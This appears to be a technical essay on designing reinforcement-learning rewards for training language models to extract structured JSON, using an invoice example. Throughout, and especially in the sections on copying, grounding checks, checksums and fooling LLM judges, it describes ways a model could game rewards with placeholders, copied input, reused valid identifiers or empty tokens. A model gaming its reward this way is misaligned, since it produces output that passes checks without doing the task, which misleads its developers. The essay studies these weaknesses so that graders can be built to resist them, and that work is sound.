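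Hu and Wu report that validity rose quickly over the first 100 steps and that correctness then climbed more slowly until step 250. They call this order emergent, though they also say they weighted validity and structure more heavily to produce it.

The second phase almost certainly depends on the correctness term. Once nearly every recipe parses and has the right keys, the structural terms cancel out, as any saturated schema score does. Correctness then determines the advantages despite its low weight.

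Hu and Wu removed the validity, structure and format terms one at a time, but they never removed the correctness term, which is the experiment that would settle this. Without the validity term, valid output fell to 68.3 percent. Without the structure term, structural accuracy fell from 89.7 to 45.6 percent. Content accuracy stayed between 83.0 and 85.0 percent throughout, and it was highest without the structure term. The model evidently could learn content without a separate reward for the required keys.

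One of their comparison models comes close to the missing experiment. They trained it with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. In each pair, the preferred output was valid and the rejected one was invalid. With this purely structural signal, content accuracy reached 82.0 percent, 2 points higher than with supervised tuning and 2.5 points lower than with the full reward. A structural signal may help content slightly, or the score may have risen only because fewer outputs lost marks for being broken.

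The paper's numbers warrant some caution. Its results include a baseline, PPO with a memory-saving method called LoRA, that its limitations section lists as missing. Hu and Wu found that most of the trained model's remaining failures were valid JSON with incorrect values.

### Format-only rewards in mathematics

There is better evidence from mathematics that content can improve under a reward that ignores it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with several rewards that did not depend on the right answer. One was a format reward, which gave a response 1 if it contained a non-empty `\boxed{}`, the command that marks a final answer, and 0 otherwise. After 300 steps with this reward, the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark had risen 13.8 points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

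This reward closely resembles a schema with one required, non-empty string. The model could have earned full marks by writing `\boxed{0}` every time, but it kept solving problems. So rewarding form alone doesn't always make a model neglect content, at least over 300 steps.

Shao and colleagues traced the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it did so in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 35.0 percent for answers without code. Format training raised the share of answers with code to around 90 percent. The gain disappeared when the reward also required responses to avoid the word "python".

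Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this habit or used code badly, mostly stayed flat or got worse under rewards that ignored correctness. Some of Qwen's gain may also have been temporary. The format-trained model scored 71.4 percent at step 150, about eight points higher than at step 300, and no other reward shows a comparable drop.

Researchers disagree about why such rewards work, and much of the later research concerns random rewards rather than format rewards. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues emphasise clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional, so tokens that are already likely can gain more probability, and training can strengthen existing behaviour even when the reward is random. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this effect is too small to teach a model anything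 directly, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards, including format-only rewards, helps the model retrieve memorised answers. Some evidence fits that account. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first part of their text, against 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. The review treats the question as open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards make a behaviour more usable when the starting model can already produce it from the input.

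Chandak, Goel and Prabhu offer a plainer explanation. They argue that *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers reported starting scores that were too low, and that training may mainly have taught the models to work with the test's answer format. Better prompts and answer parsing might achieve as much without training. This result is disappointing for a maths researcher, but a developer whose extractor keeps returning "£492.00" in the wrong format would welcome training that teaches the right one.

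None of these explanations involves a format reward teaching a model to solve problems it could not solve before. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The comparison with extraction is also limited because the maths model could reason at length before it filled in the answer box, whereas a model producing an invoice record can do so only before it starts the JSON.

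### Whether constrained decoding makes the reward redundant

Defenders of a schema reward can argue that it is still useful alongside constrained decoding, because decoders don't accept every schema. Where constrained decoding does make every output valid, the reward gives the model nothing more to learn from. But when *ExtractBench* repeated its 210 attempts with the providers' structured output modes, the share of valid outputs fell from 51 to 37 percent. The résumé schema had produced valid JSON in 26 of 42 attempts with an ordinary prompt, but every attempt failed in structured mode because all the providers rejected the schema. Anthropic's mode did not allow recursive schemas, and Google's documentation warned that very large or deeply nested ones might fail. With schemas like these, developers have to rely on the model to get the structure right.

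Other developers serve models without constrained decoding to save time. In tests by Hu and Wu, the open-source decoding library Outlines slowed their model from about 91 tokens per second to 15. It also made every output valid, while RL-Struct left about 8 percent invalid. If those failures are independent, one retry would bring the valid share above 99 percent with modest extra computation. The slowdown may be smaller with newer engines such as XGrammar, which Lu and colleagues credit with faster decoding.

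The third reply is that constraints can damage the content. In principle they shouldn't, but *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write 89,000, the constraint blocks the comma, and the model writes 890000 instead of 89000.

The measured effects of enforcing a schema vary widely. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, it changed the value accuracy of three models by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that constraints helped weaker models but lowered the first-attempt accuracy of one large model, Hermes-4-405B, from 92.5 to 35.0 percent. In *ExtractBench*, the constraint lowered GPT-5's score on credit agreements from 86.9 to 70.0 percent. It raised the model's score on research papers from zero to 32.3 percent, because GPT-5 had returned no valid JSON for them without the constraint.

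If a model loses accuracy in this way, its developer could turn the constraint off and train the model to produce valid JSON without it. The developer would need to check the values themselves to confirm that accuracy had recovered, because 89000 and 890000 would both pass a schema check for a number.

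## The case for comparing each field with a reference value

A grader can most directly tell 89000 from 890000 by comparing both with the correct figure. Advocates of reference values argue that a score measures extraction only if a correct value earns more than an incorrect one. The grader therefore compares each field of the output with its reference value in the training data.

If the reward is the share of the eight invoice fields that match their reference values, the correct Harlow Paper record scores 1. The placeholder, copied-input and filler records each score 0.25, because their currency and purchase order happen to be right. In a group of those four records, GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Under the schema-only reward, all four had an advantage of zero.

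Scoring by field also gives partial credit, in line with OpenAI's advice to use a smooth score instead of pass or fail. Rewarding only perfect records would provide less to learn from, because they can be rare. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model that Feng and colleagues used got every field right in 4.4 percent of its records, even counting near matches. At that rate, about 70 percent of groups of eight records would contain no perfect record, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

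### Two examples from OpenAI

OpenAI's simpler example extracts a name and an email address, such as John Doe and john.doe@gmail.com. The reward is

(*name* + *email*) / 2

The email part is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The name part is a similarity score between 0 and 1, so a misspelling lowers it only slightly. A record scores at least 0.5 if the email is right and at most 0.5 if it is wrong.

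A wrong name can still earn partial credit. OpenAI computes the similarity with a library called rapidfuzz, whose basic measure counts the characters that two strings share in the same order, doubles that number and divides by their combined length. On this measure "Jane Roe" scores 0.625 against "John Doe", so a record with that name and a wrong email address would get 0.31 even though both fields are wrong. The exact test on the email address does the most to keep the scores of wrong records low, because an email address is hard to guess.

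The other example is the security-policy task with the fields `compliant` and `explanation`. Its reward is

0.5 × *compliant* + 0.5 × *explanation*

The `compliant` part is 1 if the label equals the reference label. For `explanation`, GPT-4o reads the policy, the reference explanation and the model's explanation, and returns a number from 0 to 1. OpenAI's grading prompt describes five levels, from 1.0 for a fully correct answer to 0.0 for one that is irrelevant, is wrong or invents details of the policy.

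A grader that uses reference values can still reward bad answers. Four of the six sample questions have "yes" as their reference label, so a model that always answered "yes" with a worthless explanation would average 0.33. One of the graded examples in the prompt gives 0.5 to an answer claiming that the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy does not mention. GPT-4o receives neither the question nor the label, so it can't detect an explanation that contradicts the label.

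The sample training prompts contain the questions but not the policy, so a model trained on them would have to learn the policy's contents from its rewards. OpenAI offers the data as an illustration, but the example shows a general limit of this method, which rewards a matching value whether the model read it in a document, remembered it or guessed it.

### Comparison rules for each type of field

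Different fields need different comparison rules. An invoice number with one wrong digit is useless, while a vendor name with one wrong letter may be good enough. *ExtractBench* writes the rule into the schema, where each field has an `evaluation_config` entry that names the comparison to use. The table shows how the main rules in *ExtractBench* apply to the invoice, with line items added as an example of a list.

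| Kind of value | Rule | Invoice field |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Exact match | invoice_number |
| Fixed label | Exact match, ignoring case | currency |
| Text that may contain typos | Similarity of at least 0.8 | vendor |
| Amount | Within 0.1 percent | subtotal, tax, total |
| Free text | Same meaning, according to a model | none |
| List of objects | A model pairs up the items | line items |

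Graders usually clean values before testing for an **exact match**. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026), a study of course and grade records, trims spaces, lowercases text and converts numbers to one type before comparing. Without such cleaning, a grader can mark correct answers wrong because of their formatting. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, describes a parser that rejects "1/2" because the reference is "0.5", and warns that such a reward teaches a model to suit the parser. But cleaning can also erase real differences. If the grader converts invoice numbers to numeric values, it treats 0447 and 447 as the same invoice.

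**Numeric tolerance** has to fit the task. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), a study of research on growing crops together, accepts differences of up to 2 percent after converting units. For the Harlow Paper total, that would allow anything from £482.16 to £501.84. The 0.1 percent rule in *ExtractBench* would allow an error of up to 49p. Either tolerance may be reasonable for rounded figures, but an accounts system needs the exact amount.

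**Date parsing** converts "3 March 2026" and "2026-03-03" to the same form before comparing them. A separate benchmark from July 2026, also named *ExtractBench*, does this but allows no numeric tolerance and uses no model as a judge. The date 04/03/2026 means 4 March in Britain and 3 April in the United States, so a parser set to the wrong convention will reject right answers and accept wrong ones. A test on the Harlow Paper invoice would not reveal this problem because the invoice's day and month are both 3.

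**Fuzzy matching** counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. Turning "Harlow Paper Ltd" into "Harlow Paper Limited" takes four insertions. Dividing by the longer length, 20, and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity of 0.80, which just reaches the threshold in the table. "Barlow Paper Ltd", which could be a different company, differs from "Harlow Paper Ltd" by one character out of 16 and scores 0.94. Fuzzy matching can therefore score a wrong company name higher than a correct one.

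A grader needs to align the items in an output list with those in the reference before comparing them. Suppose an invoice has three line items and the output omits the first. A grader that compares by position checks the second item against the reference's first and the third against the reference's second, and marks both wrong. *Extract-0* (2025), which describes a model trained for document extraction, instead uses bipartite matching to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

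Once the items are paired, the grader can calculate precision (the share of output items that are right) and recall (the share of reference items that the output contains). F1 combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the output contains two of the three reference items and no others, precision is 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8.

Finding the best pairing can be slow for long lists. *SCRIBES* (2025), which trains models to write extraction scripts for web pages, matches the most similar pair first, then the next most similar, for up to 60 seconds. It estimates the scores of any remaining matches from the average of those already made. That probably overstates the total score, since the best pairs are matched first.

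**Semantic matching** uses a model to judge whether two values mean the same thing. If the reference value is "Harlow Paper Ltd", it can accept "Harlow Paper Limited" and reject "Barlow Paper Ltd", which counting edits can't do reliably. *ExtractBench* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and lets developers add instructions, such as treating "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equal.

A careless instruction can make the judge far too lenient. The reward prompt in *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images with the help of search, tells the judge to accept any range that contains the true value, so "1990-2000" matches "1995". Under that rule, "between £1 and £1 million" would be correct for any invoice total in that range, if the field accepted text. A model in training could learn to give wider ranges, although the prompt alone doesn't show that any did. OpenAI warns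 that models sometimes exploit weaknesses in a model grader, and suggests comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts.

The six models tested in *ExtractBench* passed 844 of 18,516 field checks, or 4.6 percent, under its mixture of rules. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 6.9 percent. These totals are a poor measure of reading ability, because 84 percent of the checks came from the company filings for which no model produced valid JSON. On credit agreements, the four models whose services accepted such long PDFs passed 81 to 87 percent of the checks.

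The paper's sports results show how much the rule for comparing lists can affect a score. Ninety percent of the outputs were valid, but only 12.5 percent of fields passed. According to the paper, this rule penalised differences in how the models nested the athletes' records, even where most of the individual values were right.

### Real errors and harmless differences

*The Structured Output Benchmark* measures validity and value accuracy separately, on text passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings. The models received transcripts of the scans and recordings, so the scores do not depend on their vision or hearing. These are the results for the model with the most accurate values on each source:

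| Source | Model | Valid records | Values exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

On text, GPT-5.4 produced valid records 99.97 percent of the time, but only 48.6 percent of its records were right in every field.

The value scores are somewhat too low, because the benchmark requires an exact match and compares lists by position. The paper's examples of mismatches include real errors, such as an age range of "25 to 35" when the range given in the meeting was 15 to 35, and harmless differences, such as "First of December" for "December 1st". The paper gives no counts, so the share of harmless mismatches is unknown.

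The boundary between real errors and harmless differences is partly a matter of opinion. The benchmark treats "ISITEK" in place of "ISITEK Project" as a real error, but dropping the prefix "ISBN:" from a book number as harmless. Another developer might accept both.

A softer score does not necessarily solve the problem. The benchmark also reports a word-overlap score, which is F1 calculated on the words in each value. Applying its formula to four of the paper's examples gives:

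| Reference | Output | Type of mismatch | Exact match | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country music artist | American country music artist | Real error | 0 | 0.86 |
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | Real error | 0 | 0.57 |
| December 1st | First of December | Harmless | 0 | 0.40 |
| American | United States | Harmless | 0 | 0 |

Exact match scores all four the same, while word overlap scores both real errors higher than both harmless differences. If a developer used word overlap as a reward, a model could get a higher reward for changing a number than for rewording a date. For short values, a rule designed for the field's type is safer than a general measure of similarity.

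### Scores that reward copying

Some comparisons with a reference value still don't test whether the answer is right. OpenAI's string grader has a `like` option, which returns 1 if the output contains the reference. Suppose a developer uses it for the two free-text fields on the invoice, and a model copies the entire document into both. The copy contains "Harlow Paper Ltd" and "4471", so both fields pass. Together with the currency and purchase order, which match by luck, the record passes four of eight fields, twice as many as the placeholder record. The invoice date would still fail because it appears on the invoice as 3 March 2026, and so would the amounts, because copied text is not a number. Copying would score even higher if the schema declared every field as text.

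Scores based only on recall have the same weakness. If a reference list has three items and the output has 50, including those three, recall is 1. The extra items reduce precision to 0.06 and F1 to 0.11. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their field-match score mainly captures recall, and that a model could add many unwanted fields and still score well.

A score can also compare which fields are filled, without comparing their values. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* combines a measure that compares values with two that check only whether fields filled in the output are also filled in the reference, and vice versa. The Acme Corp record would get full marks on both presence checks. The study uses them to evaluate models, not train them, but as rewards they would favour plausible filler.

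### Combining structure and values

Most developers want output that is both valid and right, so they combine the two scores. One option is a weighted sum, with 0.3 for passing the schema and 0.7 for the share of fields that match:

```python
def grade(sample, item):
    invoice = json.loads(sample["output_text"])
    valid = jsonschema.Draft202012Validator(SCHEMA).is_valid(invoice)
    reference = item["reference"]
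    right = sum(matches(field, invoice.get(field), value)
                for field, value in reference.items())
    return 0.3 * valid + 0.7 * right / len(reference)
```

The function `matches`, which the developer has to write, applies the rule for each field and returns true or false.

The placeholder record is valid and has two of eight fields right, so it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. Suppose an extraction gets six fields right but misreads the invoice number and gives the total as the text "£492.00". It breaks the schema and scores 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, slightly more than the placeholder record. With five fields right, it would score 0.4375, which is less than the placeholder record.

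More generally, let *w* be the weight on the schema, *a* the share of fields right in an invalid extraction and *b* the share right in a valid placeholder record. The extraction scores higher only if

*a* − *b* > *w* / (1 − *w*)

With *w* = 0.3, the invalid extraction needs a lead of 43 percentage points over the valid placeholder record. With *w* = 0.5, it would need a lead of more than 100 points, so the placeholder record could never score lower.

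Another option is a cut-off, which gives every invalid output zero before the grader checks its values. The extraction with six correct fields then scores 0, and the placeholder record still scores 0.475. Developers can also create a cut-off by accident. If `matches` attempts to subtract 492 from the text "£492.00", the code crashes and OpenAI's service gives the whole response zero.

A cut-off makes sense for measuring a finished system, because the accounts software would reject the invalid record anyway. But as a training reward, it ignores the six correct values. The harm is greatest when a model seldom produces a full, valid record, because it then rarely produces a correct one, which would score 1.0 and beat both.

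GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small difference in reward can produce the same advantages as a large one. In a group of four placeholder records and four of these extractions, the higher-scoring kind gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. This is true whether the gap is 0.05, as in the weighted sum, or 0.475, as with the cut-off.

Published rewards vary in how they handle this. *Agents-K1* (2026), which trains a model to extract entities and relations, gives 0.2 for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right tags, 0.1 for a JSON object and 0.7 times F1 for the content. An empty object with the right tags therefore earns 0.3 without any extraction. *Extract-0* gives no marks to output that doesn't parse or lacks required fields, and otherwise averages the fields' similarity to the reference. As the paper describes it, a wrong type alone does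 not remove all the marks, so the other fields would still earn theirs if one contained "£492.00".

Feng and colleagues use a multiplier instead. Their reward is −0.1 if the output is not valid JSON, and otherwise

*R* = *α* · *m*²

where *m* is the share of reference fields that match and *α* is 1.0 if the output satisfies the schema and 0.8 if it does not. Validity earns nothing by itself here, because it only scales what the values have earned. Squaring reduces the reward for a few lucky matches and makes the last corrections worth the most. Going from seven to eight correct fields adds 0.23, while going from zero to one adds 0.016.

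Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, describe a model called ThinkJSON, which turns manufacturing records into JSON. Its main reward is

*R* = ½ · [*k* / *u* + min(*ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂) / max(*ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂)]

where *k* is the number of keys whose values equal the reference, *u* is the number of different keys in the output and reference together, and *ℓ*₁ and *ℓ*₂ are the lengths of the two objects. The grader rounds the result to one decimal place and gives zero to output that doesn't parse. A separate reward of 0 or 1 checks for the reasoning and answer tags.

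| Record | 0.3/0.7 sum | Same sum with cut-off | Feng and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight fields right | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| Six right, one type error | 0.525 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.9 |
| Placeholders, two right | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.063 | 0.5 or 0.6 |

The multiplier separates the flawed extraction from the placeholder record most clearly, by a factor of about seven. The last score in the table depends on whether length means characters or keys, which the paper leaves unclear.

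The length term in ThinkJSON's reward is a weakness because an object of the right length earns 0.5 even if every value is wrong. The Acme Corp record scores 0.6. Because of rounding, a record with seven correct fields scores no higher than one with six, as both get 0.9. The published algorithm also compares only the outermost keys, so an entire section of a nested record counts as one value, and a single error inside it loses the credit for the whole section.

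### Results from training

Feng and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model on 14,000 examples with the multiplier reward and compared the result with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. All scores are percentages, and the last two columns count near matches.

| Training | Schema-valid | Fields right | Whole record right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement, 14,000 examples | 72.0 | 47.1 | 4.9 |
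| Supervised, 14,000 examples | 81.3 | 54.9 | 6.5 |
| Supervised, 50,000 examples | 85.8 | 56.5 | 7.1 |
| Supervised, 50,000, then reinforcement | 86.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |

Feng and colleagues used a reward that depended mainly on values, but reinforcement learning raised validity by 13.3 points and field accuracy by only 1.5. Comparing values therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn to read better. They suspect that their small model could learn little from its own attempts and more from imitating stronger models' answers.

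One practical objection is that a developer who has a full set of reference values could simply train the model to imitate them, which worked better in this experiment. Hu and Wu found the opposite with their recipe model. Neither experiment settles whether a value-based reward is better than a schema-only one, because neither included a comparison model trained on the schema check alone.

Agarwal and colleagues report stronger results. On about 6,500 test records, their model, ThinkJSON, got 62.4 percent of fields right on average, compared with 42.9 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.4 percent for the much larger DeepSeek R1. Only 0.27 percent of its extracted text was extraneous or malformed, compared with about 11 percent for the other two. But they tuned the model on 10,000 supervised examples after its reinforcement training and do not report scores from before that tuning, so the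 gain could come from either stage.

### The cost of reference values

Labelling time depends mostly on the schema. In *ExtractBench*, annotators took about 17 minutes to label each credit agreement, which had 13 fields and averaged 137 pages. At that rate, 200 examples, the top of AWS's suggested range, would take about 58 hours. Company filings took eight hours each, so 200 of them would take 1,600 hours. A short form like the invoice takes relatively little time to label, and companies that have been typing invoices into an accounts system for years may already have the labels. For very large schemas, the time required is a good reason to look for checks that need no labels.

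Reference values also contain mistakes. Reviewers of *The Structured Output Benchmark* estimated that about 3 percent of its text records still had errors after people and a model had checked them. Feng and colleagues used training labels from other models, without human verification.

An error in a reference value does more damage when a model makes the same error. Suppose a typist recorded the Harlow Paper total as 429 instead of 492. If all eight responses give 492, they all lose the same mark and the error has no effect on training. If one response gives 429 and the records are otherwise identical, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven correct ones get −0.38. Random typing errors seldom match a model's mistakes. A consistent error, such as entering the subtotal as the total, is more dangerous because a model is likely to make it too, and training will then reinforce it.

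Finally, some fields have several right answers. Feng and colleagues, whose labels record only one, found that models often lost whole-record matches by giving a different answer with the same meaning. A developer can list every acceptable answer for a field, as *Glance-or-Gaze* allows. For a vendor name, the list might contain "Harlow Paper Ltd", "Harlow Paper Limited" and "Harlow Paper". This doesn't help with open questions such as the purpose of a purchase, where nobody can list the answers in advance. OpenAI advises rewriting the task if experts working independently from the same information don't reach the same answer.

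## The case for checking values without a reference answer

Reference values can be expensive to prepare. Supporters of label-free checks argue that a grader can test a good deal without them. It can look for a value in the input, compare it with outside records such as a list of real places, and test whether the fields agree with each other. A second model can also read the input and output and judge whether the input supports the output. All of these checks accept some wrong outputs, so a developer needs to know how easily a model could produce them.

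### Grounding checks

A grounding check tests whether the input supports a value. The simplest version searches the document for the value as text. On the Harlow Paper invoice, it finds "Harlow Paper Ltd" and "4471" and rejects "Acme Corp" and "INV-001".

A carelessly coded search loses much of this benefit because it can accept placeholders and reject correct values. Python treats the empty string as part of every string, so a blank vendor passes. A subtotal of 0 also passes, because the character "0" occurs in "£410.00". The correct date fails, because the record has 2026-03-03 and the invoice has "3 March 2026". A usable check rejects blanks, compares whole amounts instead of characters, and converts dates and currency signs to a common form before searching.

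The easiest way to pass a text search is to copy the input. The copied-input record puts the whole invoice in `vendor`, and it passes on that field unless the grader limits the length. Amount and date fields don't need a limit because they can't hold a paragraph. Some models already tend to select long spans. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to highlight the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles, and it marked more than half the document in 81 percent of cases in one collection and 70 percent in another.

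A developer can also ask the model to return a supporting quotation with each value. *ChestPheNoT* (2026), which trains small models to extract findings from radiology reports, requires at least one piece of evidence for every finding. Its training reward checks only that the evidence list is not empty. The system compares the quotations with the report only when it is in use, so an invented quotation would get the same training reward as a real one. To discourage invented quotations, the grader has to make that comparison during training.

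Requiring a citation to an exact location may be too strict for current systems. The July 2026 *ExtractBench* counts a field as grounded only if both the value and its citation are correct. The best system had an F1 score of 84.9 percent when it had to cite the right page, but 46.4 percent when it had to cite the right words.

Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a grounding reward. The task was event extraction, in which the model finds the word that signals an event (the trigger) and the people, places and things involved (the arguments). The grounding reward is

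*R* = ½ · (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

where *s*₁ is the share of extracted triggers that appear word for word in the text and *s*₂ is the same share for arguments. Each share is zero if the model extracts nothing of that kind, so an empty output earns nothing. But one trigger and one argument copied from the text earn 1, as much as a complete extraction, even if the event type is wrong.

Adding the grounding reward to one based on validity and reference labels raised the average F1 across seven datasets from 27.36 to 28.73, with gains on four datasets and losses on three. The model also missed 2,422 more arguments, the largest increase from any reward tested, which fits a formula that rewards a few safe extractions. Hallucinations fell by 152 to 196 in every version, including those without the grounding reward, so the drop is hard to attribute to grounding. Both *EAGER* and *ChestPheNoT* also rewarded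 agreement with reference labels, so neither shows what grounding would achieve alone.

Another reward in *EAGER* penalises oversized spans. If the reference is "Harlow Paper Ltd" and the model returns "Invoice 4471 from Harlow Paper Ltd", half the words overlap, but the penalty for the three extra words is a full point and the score is zero. This penalty needs a reference value. Without one, a developer has to set a fixed limit for each field.

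A value placed in the wrong field is harder to catch than an invented one, because it does occur in the input. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes checks for business documents that give an amount a higher score if it appears near a label such as "Total:". This helps when the layout is regular and the labels are predictable.

A text search also rejects correct values that don't appear in the document. *DocMIDE* (2026) gives the example of a receipt whose target field, 191.95, is the sum of ten amounts. If the receipt doesn't print that sum, a text search rejects the right answer. The fine-tuned model in the example answered 192.95, an error that a grader could catch by adding up the ten amounts.

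### Arithmetic and cross-field rules

Invoices suit this approach because their numbers have fixed relationships. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) validates extractions by checking that the line items add up to the subtotal and that the net total plus tax equals the gross total. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* adds a rule that the invoice date should come before the due date.

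On the Harlow Paper invoice, 410 + 82 = 492. If a model misreads the total as 429, the amounts no longer add up, and the grader detects an error without a label. But this check doesn't show which of the three amounts is wrong, so the grader has to penalise all three or the whole record.

A record of zeros satisfies the rule that subtotal plus tax must equal the total. Requiring a positive total rejects that record but still accepts the Acme Corp record, where 100 + 20 = 120. Neither rule checks the values against the document, so one consistent set of invented numbers passes on every invoice. Real numbers can also pass when they are in the wrong fields. If the subtotal of 410 and the tax of 82 are swapped, they still add up to 492, and catching the error takes another rule, such as a maximum tax rate.

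A strict rule can also penalise accurate extraction. The rule that subtotal plus tax equals total fails on an invoice with a discount or a delivery charge, unless the schema has fields for those amounts. Some suppliers also make arithmetic mistakes. If seven responses copy a supplier's mistaken total and an eighth "corrects" it, only the eighth passes, and training favours it over the faithful copies.

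The comparison also needs a small tolerance because computers store most decimal fractions approximately. In Python, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. A tolerance of half a penny is enough to cover these rounding errors.

### Checksums and lookups

Some identifiers contain digits that let a program detect typing errors. An IBAN, the international form of a bank account number, has two such digits. To test an IBAN, the program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the resulting number by 97. The remainder must be 1. This test catches any error in one digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits, and a random guess passes only about once in 97 attempts.

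But a model can reuse a known valid value instead of guessing at random. The IBAN GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 is a standard example in programming tutorials, and a model that returns it for every invoice will pass the checksum every time. The checksum for ISBNs, the identifiers for books, is weaker still. For a 13-digit ISBN, it multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and requires the sum to be a multiple of 10, so thirteen zeros pass. The grader has to check separately that the number starts with 978 or 979.

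A lookup checks whether a value appears in a list of real entries. The list can be part of the grader's code, which OpenAI limits to 256 kB. That fits around 10,000 supplier names of 20 characters each, which is enough for many companies' own supplier lists but not for a national company register.

Alex Strick (2026), in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task*, describes a lookup check for data extracted from press releases by ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. One field is the province where an event took place. His grader uses a list of the country's 34 provinces and a table of alternative spellings, because 197 of the 4,822 items have "paktya" instead of "paktia". He takes the list from an outside source because the labels include entries that are not provinces, such as "southern afghanistan".

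Strick pairs the lookup with a second test that compares the answer with the label. He argues that a grader needs both so that the model learns to give real provinces as well as the right ones. If the label is correct, the second test already gives an invented province zero, so the lookup mainly ranks a real but wrong province above an invented one. The lookup also withholds credit when a model reproduces a faulty label.

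Without labels, the developer would have to replace the second test. A grounding check is the obvious candidate, but it can accept the wrong province. Strick's sample press release opens with the dateline "KABUL" and reports that a joint force detained three suspected insurgents in Kandahar. Kabul is a real province and appears in the text, so it passes both the lookup and the grounding check. Rejecting it requires a grader that can tell where the arrests took place.

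### What a model judge needs to see

A language model can make that distinction if it has the right material. For the vendor field of the placeholder record, a grading prompt might look like this:

```text
Invoice: <full text of the invoice>
Field: vendor
Definition: the company that issued the invoice and expects payment
Value in the record: [empty string]

Answer 1 if the invoice supports this value for this field, otherwise 0.
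A blank is right only if the invoice does not give the information.
```

A judge in OpenAI's service receives only what the developer puts in its prompt. The sample prompt in OpenAI's guide includes the reference and the answer but no source document. If a developer deletes the reference and adds nothing in its place, the judge can assess only whether the answer looks plausible, and a placeholder such as "Acme Corp" looks plausible.

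The definition matters because most invoices name both a customer and a supplier, so the judge could find either name in the text. The marker for a blank matters because an empty string would otherwise leave nothing after the colon, and the judge might mistake the gap for a formatting fault, or fill in the missing name from the invoice and approve it. Separate markers for an empty string, `null` and a missing field avoid this.

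Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, tested judges that work without labels, including CONSTRUCT, a method from Cleanlab, where they both work. GPT-4.1-mini received the prompt, schema and output, and scored outputs from five models on four datasets. It found wrong fields more reliably when it judged each field in a separate call than when it judged them all at once. CONSTRUCT, which averages the results of five differently worded calls, did better than either. An ordinary judge of whole records did only moderately well.

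In training, one pass through 200 invoices, with eight responses to each and eight fields per response, takes 12,800 calls if each field is checked separately. Using five calls per record reduces that to 8,000.

Scores designed to find errors may also make poor rewards. In an example from Goh and Mueller, a record gives the date as 31 February and the total as 1530.50 instead of 1,530.00. Its four fields score 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98, with a plain average of 0.54. CONSTRUCT also uses the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest scores and is about 0.10 here. A score that low is useful for flagging the record for human review, but as a reward it would give the model almost no credit for the two correct fields.

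Researchers have begun to use similar judges as training rewards. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) trains a question-answering model with a judge that reads the retrieved documents alongside the response. It averages four checks into a reward and combines this with rewards based on reference labels. *EG-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training search agents, compared its judge with human reviewers and found that the judge was right about whether evidence supported a claim 91 percent of the time. The comparison covered only ten search sessions, and the model being trained may not have found the judge's weaknesses.

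### How easily judges are fooled

LLM judges can accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges with ten worthless responses, such as a single space, a colon and "Thought process:". Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and the response, and had to decide whether the response was correct. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these responses, on average and for the worst combination of response and test set.

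| Judge | Average wrongly accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, trained as a judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
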